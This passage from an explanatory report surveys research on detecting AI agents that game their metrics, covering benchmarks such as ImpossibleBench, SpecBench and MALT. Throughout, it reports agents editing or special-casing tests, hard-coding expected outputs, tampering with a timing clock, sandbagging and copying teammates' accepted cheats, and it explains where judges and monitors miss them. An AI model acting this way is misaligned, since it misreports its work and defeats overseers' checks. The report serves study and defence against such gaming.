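*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on trusted outputs set aside before training, instead of on the current batch. It modifies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. One gamed answer with an inflated score raises that average, which makes honest answers look worse.

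Their method gives every answer a second score, called the anchor, and measures how far the training score exceeds it. The trusted outputs show how large this discrepancy normally is. An answer with an ordinary discrepancy keeps its full weight of 1. Above a threshold q, the weight falls exponentially:

weight = e^(−λ(S − q)),

where S is the standardised discrepancy and λ sets how quickly the weight falls. The weights apply before the method computes the group's average, so a suspicious answer has little influence on how training treats the others.

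If honest answers remain exchangeable with the trusted ones, the probability that an honest answer loses weight is at most a chosen level. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on its own outputs does not ensure exchangeability. They also prove that no test based on the discrepancy between the two scores can detect gaming that inflates both equally.

In the first experiment, a small Llama model could exploit a mismatch in how the reward model received its text. Ordinary training raised the exploitable score from −1.9 to 9.6, while the answers grew to the maximum length. With STAR-GRPO, the exploitable score ended at −0.6, and the score for correctly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. But STAR-GRPO also used this second score as its reward here, and the average weight never fell below 0.98, so the change of reward probably explains most of the improvement.

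The second experiment is a better test of the weights, because both methods optimised the same reward. Qwen3-4B answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against a list of criteria. For the anchor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite assessed the answers without the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, then judged the results:

| Measure | Ordinary GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
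| Score from the training judge | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited by the training judge but not the independent one | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The training judge's score fell slightly while the independent judge's score rose, which is consistent with less gaming, but the gap between the judges remained large. The benefit came from a second opinion, since Tian and colleagues chose the threshold for this experiment in advance, without conformal calibration. They claim no coverage guarantee for that threshold.

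Wan and colleagues propose measuring a checker's weakness in a similar way. They would score an agent before and after training, using both the training checker and a panel of checkers the agent never trained against. If the training checker's score rises by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.05, the panel confirms only a quarter of the gain.

### Choosing thresholds against an opponent

An adaptive threshold depends on recent scores, which a strategic agent can influence. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) instead vary the threshold according to how much damage an attack could do at a given time. They model the choice as a game in which the defender commits to a threshold for each hour of the day, and an attacker who knows these thresholds picks the most damaging time to start. The defender's loss is the sum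 of the cost of investigating false alarms, the damage done before detection, and a cost for each change of threshold.

The example is a simulated attack on the pressure sensors of a water network, where an attack does more damage when demand is high. With a cost of 8 per false alarm, the best fixed threshold detected attacks after six hours. The best schedule was very lax until late morning, detected attacks within an hour around midday, and then allowed a three-hour delay for most of the rest of the day.

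| | Fixed threshold | Scheduled thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the worst attack | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 82.86 | 99.88 |
| Defender's total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

All the saving came from faster detection at the hours that mattered most. When each threshold change cost 45 or more instead of 10, keeping the threshold fixed was best.

These numbers come from a very noisy detector, since a cost of 82.86 implies false alarms in about 43% of hours. The method also requires the defender to know how much damage an attack would do at each hour. Evaluators of AI agents rarely have such figures, but they could still apply the principle by setting a stricter threshold for runs used to decide whether to release a model than for routine tests.

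### Comparing agents instead of looking for outliers

Any threshold on unusual scores works poorly when gaming is common or subtle, because gamed runs then don't stand out. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) studies this problem in American health insurance, where the government pays insurers more for patients with more reported diagnoses. Some insurers report diagnoses that their patients don't have, but an insurer may also report many diagnoses because its patients really are ill.

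In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, 5% of the first insurer's patients have a condition and it reports 10%, while 12% of the second insurer's patients have it and it reports about 14%. The second insurer reports the higher rate, but the first exaggerates more. Chang and colleagues therefore estimate what each insurer would have reported for the other's patients. They prove that, under their assumptions, these comparisons rank the insurers correctly by their willingness to game, even though nobody can calculate exactly how willing each one is.

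A test of the idea used synthetic data with 20 agents and 500 decisions per agent. When the agents served very different populations, seven audits guided by the best causal method found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for an outlier detector. Auditing the agents with the highest payouts could be worse than choosing at random. When the populations were similar, the causal method did no better than the outlier detector.

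An exploratory study of 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, is much weaker evidence. It compared states by how often providers diagnosed diabetes, and had no true ranking to check its result against. Its ranking correlated with the share of outpatient therapy providers that are for-profit (0.29, p = 0.036), which fits the suspicion that profit encourages gaming. But that share was one of 104 statistics compared with the ranking, and about five of those would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

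The method also assumes that the data include every relevant difference between populations and that gaming explains whatever difference remains. The second assumption is a serious problem for AI agents, because an agent may pass more tests by being better at the work, and the method would count that skill as gaming. The method suits measures that skill should not affect, such as how often an agent edits test files. In a benchmark, where all agents attempt the same tasks, comparing those rates directly is enough. The causal adjustment is useful in real deployments, where different customers give their agents different work.

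### What a designer can do

No experiment described here tests a self-adjusting alarm threshold on agents that game a metric, but the theory has practical consequences for anyone who builds such a threshold.

A designer should keep a frozen set of runs known to be honest. Balachandran shows the risk of not having such a set in detectors that store inputs flagged as suspicious and compare new inputs with them. When real outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, ordinary inputs eventually made up more than 90% of the stored collections, and the detectors' AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Balachandran then compared each input with a frozen set of ordinary ones before storing it, and the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%. Rescoring a frozen set also helps when the judge is a language model, because if the old runs receive different scores, the judge has changed, regardless of what the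 agent has done.

It is also useful to set an alarm on the threshold's own movement, because that movement adds up all the extra alarms since the start, while a recent alarm rate does not. In the example of the slow climb, the threshold moves by 0.3 in about 3,000 runs while the alarm rate stays near 6%. By Atarmla's formula, the threshold's normal fluctuation has a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so a limit of 0.3 would rarely be reached by chance.

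A designer who watches the alarm rate instead should not treat alarms as independent. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely, so the rate fluctuates less than it would if alarms were independent. In Atarmla's simulations, a detector that accounted for this caught every drift that added 1.6 percentage points to the alarm rate, while one that assumed independence caught 12%. Neither raised a false alarm in the fault-free comparison.

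When the threshold moves, something has changed, but because of the blind set, scores alone may not show whether the cause is gaming. Audits can show this, and they should include randomly chosen runs from below the threshold, because an agent that has learned to keep its scores low will never be flagged. If an agent games 2% of its unflagged runs, 150 random audits of those runs have a 95% chance of including at least one gamed run. If 300 audits find none, the company can be about 95% confident that the agent games less than 1% of its unflagged runs.

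Audits also supply new honest runs to replace an outdated reference set. These runs should come from a random sample of all runs, including flagged runs that turned out to be honest. A reference set built only from unflagged runs would lack the highest honest scores, which would make the next threshold too low.

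## Experiments with planted shortcuts: what rules can catch

Audits are laborious because someone has to work out whether the agent earned its score in each run. Experimenters can avoid most of that work by planting a shortcut in the task. If no honest solution can pass the tests, or if a log records every attempt to open a file of answers, a simple rule can label each run. But the rule detects only the shortcut its author had in mind, and how often agents take that shortcut depends heavily on the task's setup.

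### Tests that contradict the task

Suppose the delivery company's price list sets the price of a parcel at £10, but one of the ten tests requires £12. An agent that follows the price list can pass at most nine tests. If it passes all ten, it has followed that test instead of the specification.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds tasks of this kind from 103 self-contained programming problems in LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software in SWE-bench, with two versions of each. In the one-off version, an AI model changed the expected answer in a single test. In the conflicting version, it added a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent can pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate is the rate of gaming, and nobody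 has to judge individual runs.

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and wrote code with special cases for them. A rule that only checked for edits to the test files would have caught most of the Claude models' gaming and missed much of GPT-5's.

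The pass rate can still mislead. A badly made contradiction may leave the task solvable, so Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct repair and an unrepaired program against each altered SWE-bench test. They dropped any task that either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks, for which they had no reference solutions. A few agents also passed with the tests hidden, mostly by writing code that allowed for unexpected cases, which is not really cheating. The pass rate also misses agents that try to game the tests and fail.

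### Comparing visible and held-out scores

Held-out tests make a rule possible for tasks that agents can solve honestly. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 programs from scratch, from a small data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the held-out tests combine the same features as a user would. In the database task, for example, visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The measure is

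gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Across about 2,000 runs, nearly all agents came close to a full visible score, but the gaps were large. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap tended to grow with program length. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

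In the most blatant case, an agent writing a compiler stored the expected outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This version scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

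Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores "reward hacking", which is too broad. One database program scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones because its features could not share information, and the researchers say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. When they read the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more failures like this one. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap reflects a lack of skill. Showing agents more tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the compiler gap by 25 points. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate quality, but a poor measure of gaming.

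Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, narrowed the possible explanations by planting a known shortcut in the data. Agents had to build a model that predicts a number or a label, and to raise its score on a public test set. In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as one customer, and the number to predict is

learnable signal + customer's own offset + noise.

The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up each customer's offset, which nothing else in the data predicts. The lookup is useless on the held-out data, which contain only new customers. A similar task plants near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the remaining task every label is random, with even odds, so a legitimate model should score about 50%, and a consistently higher public score means the agent has fitted the public labels.

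Seven agents each attempted 180 runs, and AI judges classed 57.1% of the results as gaming. The rate was 82.5% in the repeated-customer task, 72.5% in the near-copy task and 16.3% in the coin-flip task. In the coin-flip task, accuracy typically fell by 25 points on held-out data in runs judged to be gaming and by half a point in the others. A drop alone would not have identified gaming, because about 70% of the runs judged honest also did slightly worse on held-out data. The judges saw the held-out scores, so the larger drops in runs they classed as gaming do not independently confirm their verdicts, as Prasad and colleagues acknowledge.

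In half the runs, the instructions warned against these shortcuts. The gaming rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference. The warned runs are better evidence of gaming, because an agent told only to raise the public score could fairly argue that looking up a known customer does what the task-setter asked. A low gaming rate can also mislead. Kimi K2.5 gamed only 20.8% of its runs, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments, and its rate among the rest was 46.8%.

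### Recording the act itself

A log can reveal gaming even when the score looks normal. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) routes every action an agent takes in a text-based game through a layer of software. The layer gives the agent a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, including a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code, and files that expose or alter an opponent's instructions. A fixed rule flags each use of a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same approach to command-line tasks.

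Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games. Across the four kinds of shortcut, the models took one in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one shortcut poorly predicted its rate on another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and the solution file in 10%, while o3 never read the instructions but opened the solution file in 29.1% of runs.

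In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran three checks on machine-learning tasks. They checked whether the scoring code had changed, logged every file that the training code read, and recalculated the score with a clean copy of the scoring code. If the recalculated score differed from the original but the other two checks found nothing wrong, they called the run inconclusive. In 960 control runs these rules raised no false alarms, and 11 runs with mismatched scores were classed as inconclusive. However, the control agent made no edits, so the result does not show how often the rules would flag an agent that had good reason to repair the scoring script.

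Agents based on two open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, tried to change the scoring code in half of each model's runs and never read the held-out data during training. Each model ran in two agent designs, so one design may have tried to change the code nearly every time and the other hardly ever. In that case, the rate is weak evidence about the models.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used longer tasks, such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through server logs and speeding up a program. Rules sort any gaming into six categories, based on commands, file changes and recalculated results. Gaming rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but relied less on reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. The gap suggests that heavy reinforcement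 learning encourages gaming, although the models' later training also differed in other ways.

Thaman also checked the rules by reading 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flags were wrong, all on runs where the agent had listed a folder's contents but not used what it saw. None of the unflagged runs contained gaming, but with a sample of 50, the rate among all unflagged runs could still be almost 6%. If the rules flag 65 runs in 1,000, about 61 of those flags would be right, but as many as 54 of the other 935 runs could be gamed, so recall could be little more than half.

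### Three checks on the same runs

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, detection of edited test files and AI judges on the same submissions, which shows more clearly what each method misses. They gave 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems to Codex (running GPT-5), Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro), with ten minutes per problem. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

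Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Each agent hard-coded answers to two to four of these. On the other 145 problems, Claude Code hard-coded answers three times and Codex once. Gemini never did, though it once altered the testing script. Altogether, at least 14 of the 462 submissions were gamed. Claude Code also submitted about 30 "heuristic" solutions to the unambiguous problems. These solutions work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general, and Gabor and colleagues counted them as undesirable but not as gaming.

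| Check | Gamed submissions caught | Gamed submissions missed | Other submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | Four that passed every test, three that failed even the visible tests | Four honest mistakes, three heuristic solutions |
| Detection of edited test files | 1 of 14 | All the hard-coding | Five or six harmless deletions |
| GPT-5 as judge (Codex and Claude Code only) | 10 of 12 | Two on a problem with a wrong test | 3 of 296 |

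The figures for the first two checks are totals from the published breakdown of outcomes. That breakdown lists 11 gamed submissions for Codex and Claude Code, one fewer than the 12 used to assess the judge.

The held-out check flags a submission that passes all the visible tests but fails at least one held-out test. It missed three attempts by Claude Code that hard-coded some answers but still failed visible tests. A company may not mind, because it would reject those programs anyway, but a researcher counting attempts would undercount them. The check also accepted three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, because the held-out tests came from the same pool as the visible ones and covered too few kinds of input. All four submissions with honest mistakes failed just one held-out test, so a rule that allowed one failure would have avoided those false alarms, though it might have missed some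 gaming.

Only file monitoring could catch Gemini's change to the testing script, because the submitted solution was correct. But the monitoring also flagged Gemini for deleting the script after its solution had passed, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up its own files. A rule that ignored deletions after the last test would have avoided these flags, but its author would have had to foresee the habit.

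The AI judge did best of the three checks. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 caught every gamed answer and raised one false alarm. Both of its misses were on an ambiguous problem, where an answer hard-coded to match a wrong test looked like an ordinary mistake because the judge never saw the tests. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on the unambiguous problems, but a dozen gamed cases are too few to rank the judges. The programs were also short, and judges have done much worse on large software projects.

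Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to the judge. They still consider the tests useful as a first filter that takes few resources, because the only gamed solution to an unambiguous problem that passed them all was one from Gemini, which was correct.

### Locking the environment

Once a rule can recognise a shortcut, the designer can often block it too. Thaman randomised intermediate results, verified each step, protected the scoring files and restricted which files agents could read. These measures cut the gaming rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The same rules measured gaming before and after, so an agent that switched to an unforeseen shortcut would count as honest, and the true reduction in gaming may be smaller.

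Blocking one route does nothing about the others. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that both changed the scoring code and read the held-out data, with 120 runs per model under each set of locks:

| Protection | Changing the score | Reading held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Clean copy of the scoring code | Never succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Held-out data blocked during training | Always succeeded | Never succeeded |
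| Both | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Using both protections added only about 2% to the median run time in the control runs, where the agent changed nothing. When agents did edit files, the settings that protected the scoring code added roughly 25% to 31%, partly because those agents triggered more rounds of evaluation and checking. A developer running thousands of attempts would notice the extra time, but auditing the attempts by hand would probably take longer.

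When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, gaming fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that treated the tests as special cases. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut gaming on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

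### Rejected work can still spread

Rejecting a gamed output does not end the problem if other agents can still see that output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and main analysis of each experiment fixed in advance. The agents worked on LiveCodeBench problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one wrong test and an explicit ban on cheating. In most experiments, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether the automatic check had accepted each submission.

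Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) went on to cheat.

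Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may work as permission, and the record also supplies a method for passing a test that no correct program can pass. Both probably contribute. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but most agents still copied the code. Even without an example, a single sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

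Behaviour varied greatly between models. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the shared record marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record also seems sensible, but Vaid has not tested whether that stops them from spreading.

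### Why the rates vary so much

The rates of gaming in these experiments range from 0% to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions. So no single figure can serve as a model's general rate of gaming, and none of these figures predicts how often an agent will cheat on a company's ordinary work.

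Even the effect of difficulty depends on the experiment's design. Roth and colleagues found more gaming when they made games harder, and in Thaman's tasks all 13 models gamed more on the harder versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 0% to 1.8%. But Zhong and colleagues found more gaming on tasks whose original versions were easier, probably because their tasks were impossible to solve honestly at any difficulty, while an agent still had to understand the software well enough to cheat.

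A rule may need revision even when its writer knows what to look for. In Vaid's first experiment, only 78% of the automatic detector's flags were right, and a revision raised that above 99%. Agents do not need planted shortcuts to try to cheat. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating has attempted it, and later audits of existing benchmarks have found shortcuts their designers did not intend.

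The newest rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

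These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was harmful and not what the task-setter intended, but a rule that detects edited tests would not flag it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes it hard for a company to judge how closely the scenarios resemble its own work.

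## Tests on labelled cases: rules compared with AI judges

An experimenter who plants a shortcut knows in advance what the gaming will look like. To test a checker on gaming that nobody planned, researchers need transcripts that people have already read and labelled. They can then have several checkers judge the same transcripts and compare the verdicts with the labels.

### Finding natural cases of gaming

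In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. To find cases of gaming, METR searched its records for implausible scores and suspicious keywords, used models to classify some transcripts, and had people review every suspected case. It found only 103 natural cases, in which nobody had asked the agent to game the task. Another 1,505 transcripts come from agents that METR told to misbehave in other ways, mostly by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

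METR tested its judges only on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed, 1,014 of which were honest. It presumes that the other 8,229 are honest but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be nearly 500 mislabelled transcripts, almost five times the number of known gamed ones, so including the unreviewed transcripts would have penalised judges for some correct flags.

Each judge read a transcript in pieces, with the opening messages repeated for context, and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best AUROC was 0.96 for gaming and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR's staff could review about as many false alarms as a 5% false positive rate would produce. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of the gamed runs and 78% of the sandbagged ones.

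The 87% recall is based on only about 100 gamed runs, so its margin of error is plus or minus six or seven percentage points. It also excludes any gaming that METR's searches missed, so recall on all gaming could be lower. But METR gave every judge the same simple prompt and made little effort to improve it, so a better prompt might catch more.

Reading the agent's reasoning made little difference to how well the judges detected gaming, although it helped them detect sandbagging. METR suspects that gaming usually leaves traces in the code, while an agent that underperforms on purpose can look merely incompetent. The evidence on gaming is weak because few of the gamed runs had visible reasoning. METR also had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning to make it vaguer, shorter, multilingual or full of distractions, and the judges' results hardly changed.

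Some of the misses were basic. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program interfered with the clock that timed it. The code for this was in plain view, but the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and described the agent's optimisations as valid. A rule that timed the program with an outside clock would have caught this. The judges also rarely gave intermediate scores, which leaves few useful thresholds to choose from.

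### Judging one transcript or several

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a benchmark of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations because natural cases are scarce. The agent games the task in 268 of them and works honestly in 249. The prompts for the honest conversations asked for behaviour that takes effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the drafts and rejected about 19%.

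The judges read the transcripts either singly or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. Deshpande and colleagues call this score the "detection rate", but it is not the share of gaming that the judge caught. It is a macro F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

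Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising gamed transcripts and one for recognising honest ones. By the usual formula, a judge that flagged nothing would score about 33% on the full set, and one that tossed a coin about 50%. A judge that raised no false alarms but caught only one gamed transcript in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 was similar to this last judge when it judged transcripts one at a time. All its flags were right, but it missed most of the gaming. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged transcripts in groups of ten.

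Comparison probably helps because honest transcripts show the judge what ordinary work looks like. Judges were also better at identifying the kind of gaming when 90% of the transcripts in a group were honest than when 25% were. Developers who use GRPO already have several attempts at each task to compare. But if most of those attempts use the same trick, it may look normal to the judge.

TRACE also tested whether judges could explain what the agent had done wrong. Deshpande and colleagues separate gaming that is visible in the form of the work from gaming that is visible only in its meaning. If an agent extends a test's time limit so that slow code passes, the changed limit is visible in the code. Other agents fill their code with long, empty comments to raise a documentation score, which a judge can recognise only by asking whether the comments would help a reader.

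When judges correctly flagged a transcript, their explanations matched the labelled category far better for gaming visible in form (F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.95) than for gaming visible in meaning (0 to 0.4). Because this comparison covers only correctly flagged transcripts, it does not establish that judges miss the second type more often.

The judges often wrongly excused gaming when the user in the transcript had accepted the work or the agent had mentioned the shortcut. A judge should therefore check the agent's account. Adding more judges may not help much with such errors, because the three best models agreed on 90.9% of verdicts and so probably make many of the same mistakes.

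These results are dated. METR's best judge was GPT-5, and the TRACE results come from models available in January 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since, so a current judge would probably score higher on both collections. But the agents that judges check have also become more capable.

### A rule that beat two judges

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) compared rules directly with AI judges in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* Their agents changed the settings of small computer networks. After each change, trusted software collected observations from the routers into a dossier as evidence that the change had worked.

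The test used six sound dossiers and four faulty copies of each. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, another attributed its output to the wrong command, a third included an observation that a later one contradicted, and the last presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each read all 30 dossiers three times, without knowing which were faulty, and accepted every dossier every time. A narrow rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 faulty ones.

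The test favoured the rules because the researchers wrote them for these four defects, and the checker would miss a fifth kind. The 24 faulty dossiers are variations on only six originals, and none of the defects came from an agent trying to game its evaluation. Even so, the complete failure of both judges is striking, and so is their consistency, since a judge that gives the same verdict three times may be repeating the same mistake.

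In another experiment, the contents of 27 dossiers looked satisfactory, but the evidence came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record or was out of date. A check that read only the contents accepted all 27, while rules that compared each observation's source, identity and date with the task's requirements rejected them all. Rules suit such facts well because software can record them as the evidence arrives. The delivery company, for example, could record which version of the program each test ran on and reject any result that predates the agent's last edit.

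### Which requirements can a rule decide?

Someone must first decide which requirements to give to rules. Rhodes, who found that models often make this decision badly, proposes a procedure called CoVer that relies less on their opinion. Four models independently say whether a fixed check could settle a requirement. If they all say yes, the requirement becomes a candidate. A model then writes the check, and CoVer tests whether the check meets four conditions:

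- It does more than hand the whole question back to a model.
- It reads only fields that the agent cannot write.
- Its verdict changes when someone alters a relevant fact.
- Its verdict stays the same when software rewords the record without changing the facts.

The condition about fields matters most for an agent that may game its metric. One of Rhodes's requirements forbids an agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. The record has a field for consent, but the agent fills it in, so checking that field would only show what the agent entered, not whether the customer consented. For the same reason, the delivery company should run the tests itself instead of looking for the words "all tests pass" in the agent's report.

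If a record lacks a field that the check needs, or the check crashes, CoVer sends the requirement to a judge. This requires an extra judgement, but treating missing evidence as a pass would reward an agent for breaking the check. The safeguard does not help when a check runs without errors but tests too little. For example, one of Rhodes's requirements had three clauses, and its check covered only one.

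Rhodes tested CoVer on 73 requirements for an agent that handles credit, using 36 invented records, with modest results. Unanimous agreement among the four models would have assigned 41 requirements to fixed checks, seven of them wrongly. CoVer assigned 20, three of them wrongly. Its precision was 85%, compared with 83% for unanimity, a difference that could easily be chance, and it saved 27.4% of judge calls, compared with 56.2%. Rhodes acknowledges that CoVer missed its target of beating unanimity on precision while saving a similar number of calls.

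An earlier version, which accepted a check if its verdicts agreed with those of a reference judge, worked no better. Among requirements on which the judge's verdict varied from case to case, 67% of those accepted were actually suitable for a fixed check, compared with 62% of all such requirements. A check that copies a judge also copies the judge's blind spots, so agreement is weak evidence of whether the question needed judgement.

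### Designing a better judge

Many requirements will still need a judge, and its design matters as much as the model behind it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that operate websites. It gives a process score for how well the agent carried out each part of the task and an outcome verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page gets full credit for process and fails on outcome.

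The process score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria worth a certain number of points each:

process score = points earned ÷ points available on the criteria that apply.

The judge writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the transcript. When a single step both wrote the rubric and scored the transcript, the model tended to invent criteria that suited what the agent had done. The criteria must not overlap, or the agent would lose points several times for one early mistake. The judge must not add requirements the user never stated. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the judge counts only the criterion that fits the shop's stock.

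The judge then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the rubric twice, once from the record of actions alone and once with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal that the agent claimed something it did not do. A further step checks for side effects the user did not request, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

Rosset and colleagues compared their judge with two older ones on 140 runs labelled by their own staff and 106 labelled by outside annotators. These are the results for the outcome verdict:

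| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted (own / outside labels) | Successful runs rejected (own / outside labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

With a stronger model, the older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The new design accepted the fewest failures on outside labels and rejected about as many successes as WebJudge with the same model. The outside labels give a fairer comparison because the team used its own 140 runs to develop the new judge. A developer who rewards whatever the judge accepts may prefer one that accepts fewer failures, even if it rejects more successes.

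This test measured whether agents succeeded, so it does not show how much gaming the judge would catch. Separate verdicts on outcome and process should still help catch gaming. The pasted fix in the delivery example has a good outcome but a bad process, which a single overall score could hide.

A judge can also investigate instead of only reading. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave a separate model, the critic, access to the agent's finished work so that it could run its own checks. Some critics worked from the task's requirements alone, while others also followed up the agent's claims and assumptions. The critic then sent its findings to the agent, which could revise the work. The table shows the average gain in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, for seven coding models on two benchmarks:

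| What guided the critic | What it saw besides the task | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Changes | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Task and agent's claims | Changes | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Task | Changes and transcript | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Task and agent's claims | Changes and transcript | 8.4 | 6.1 |

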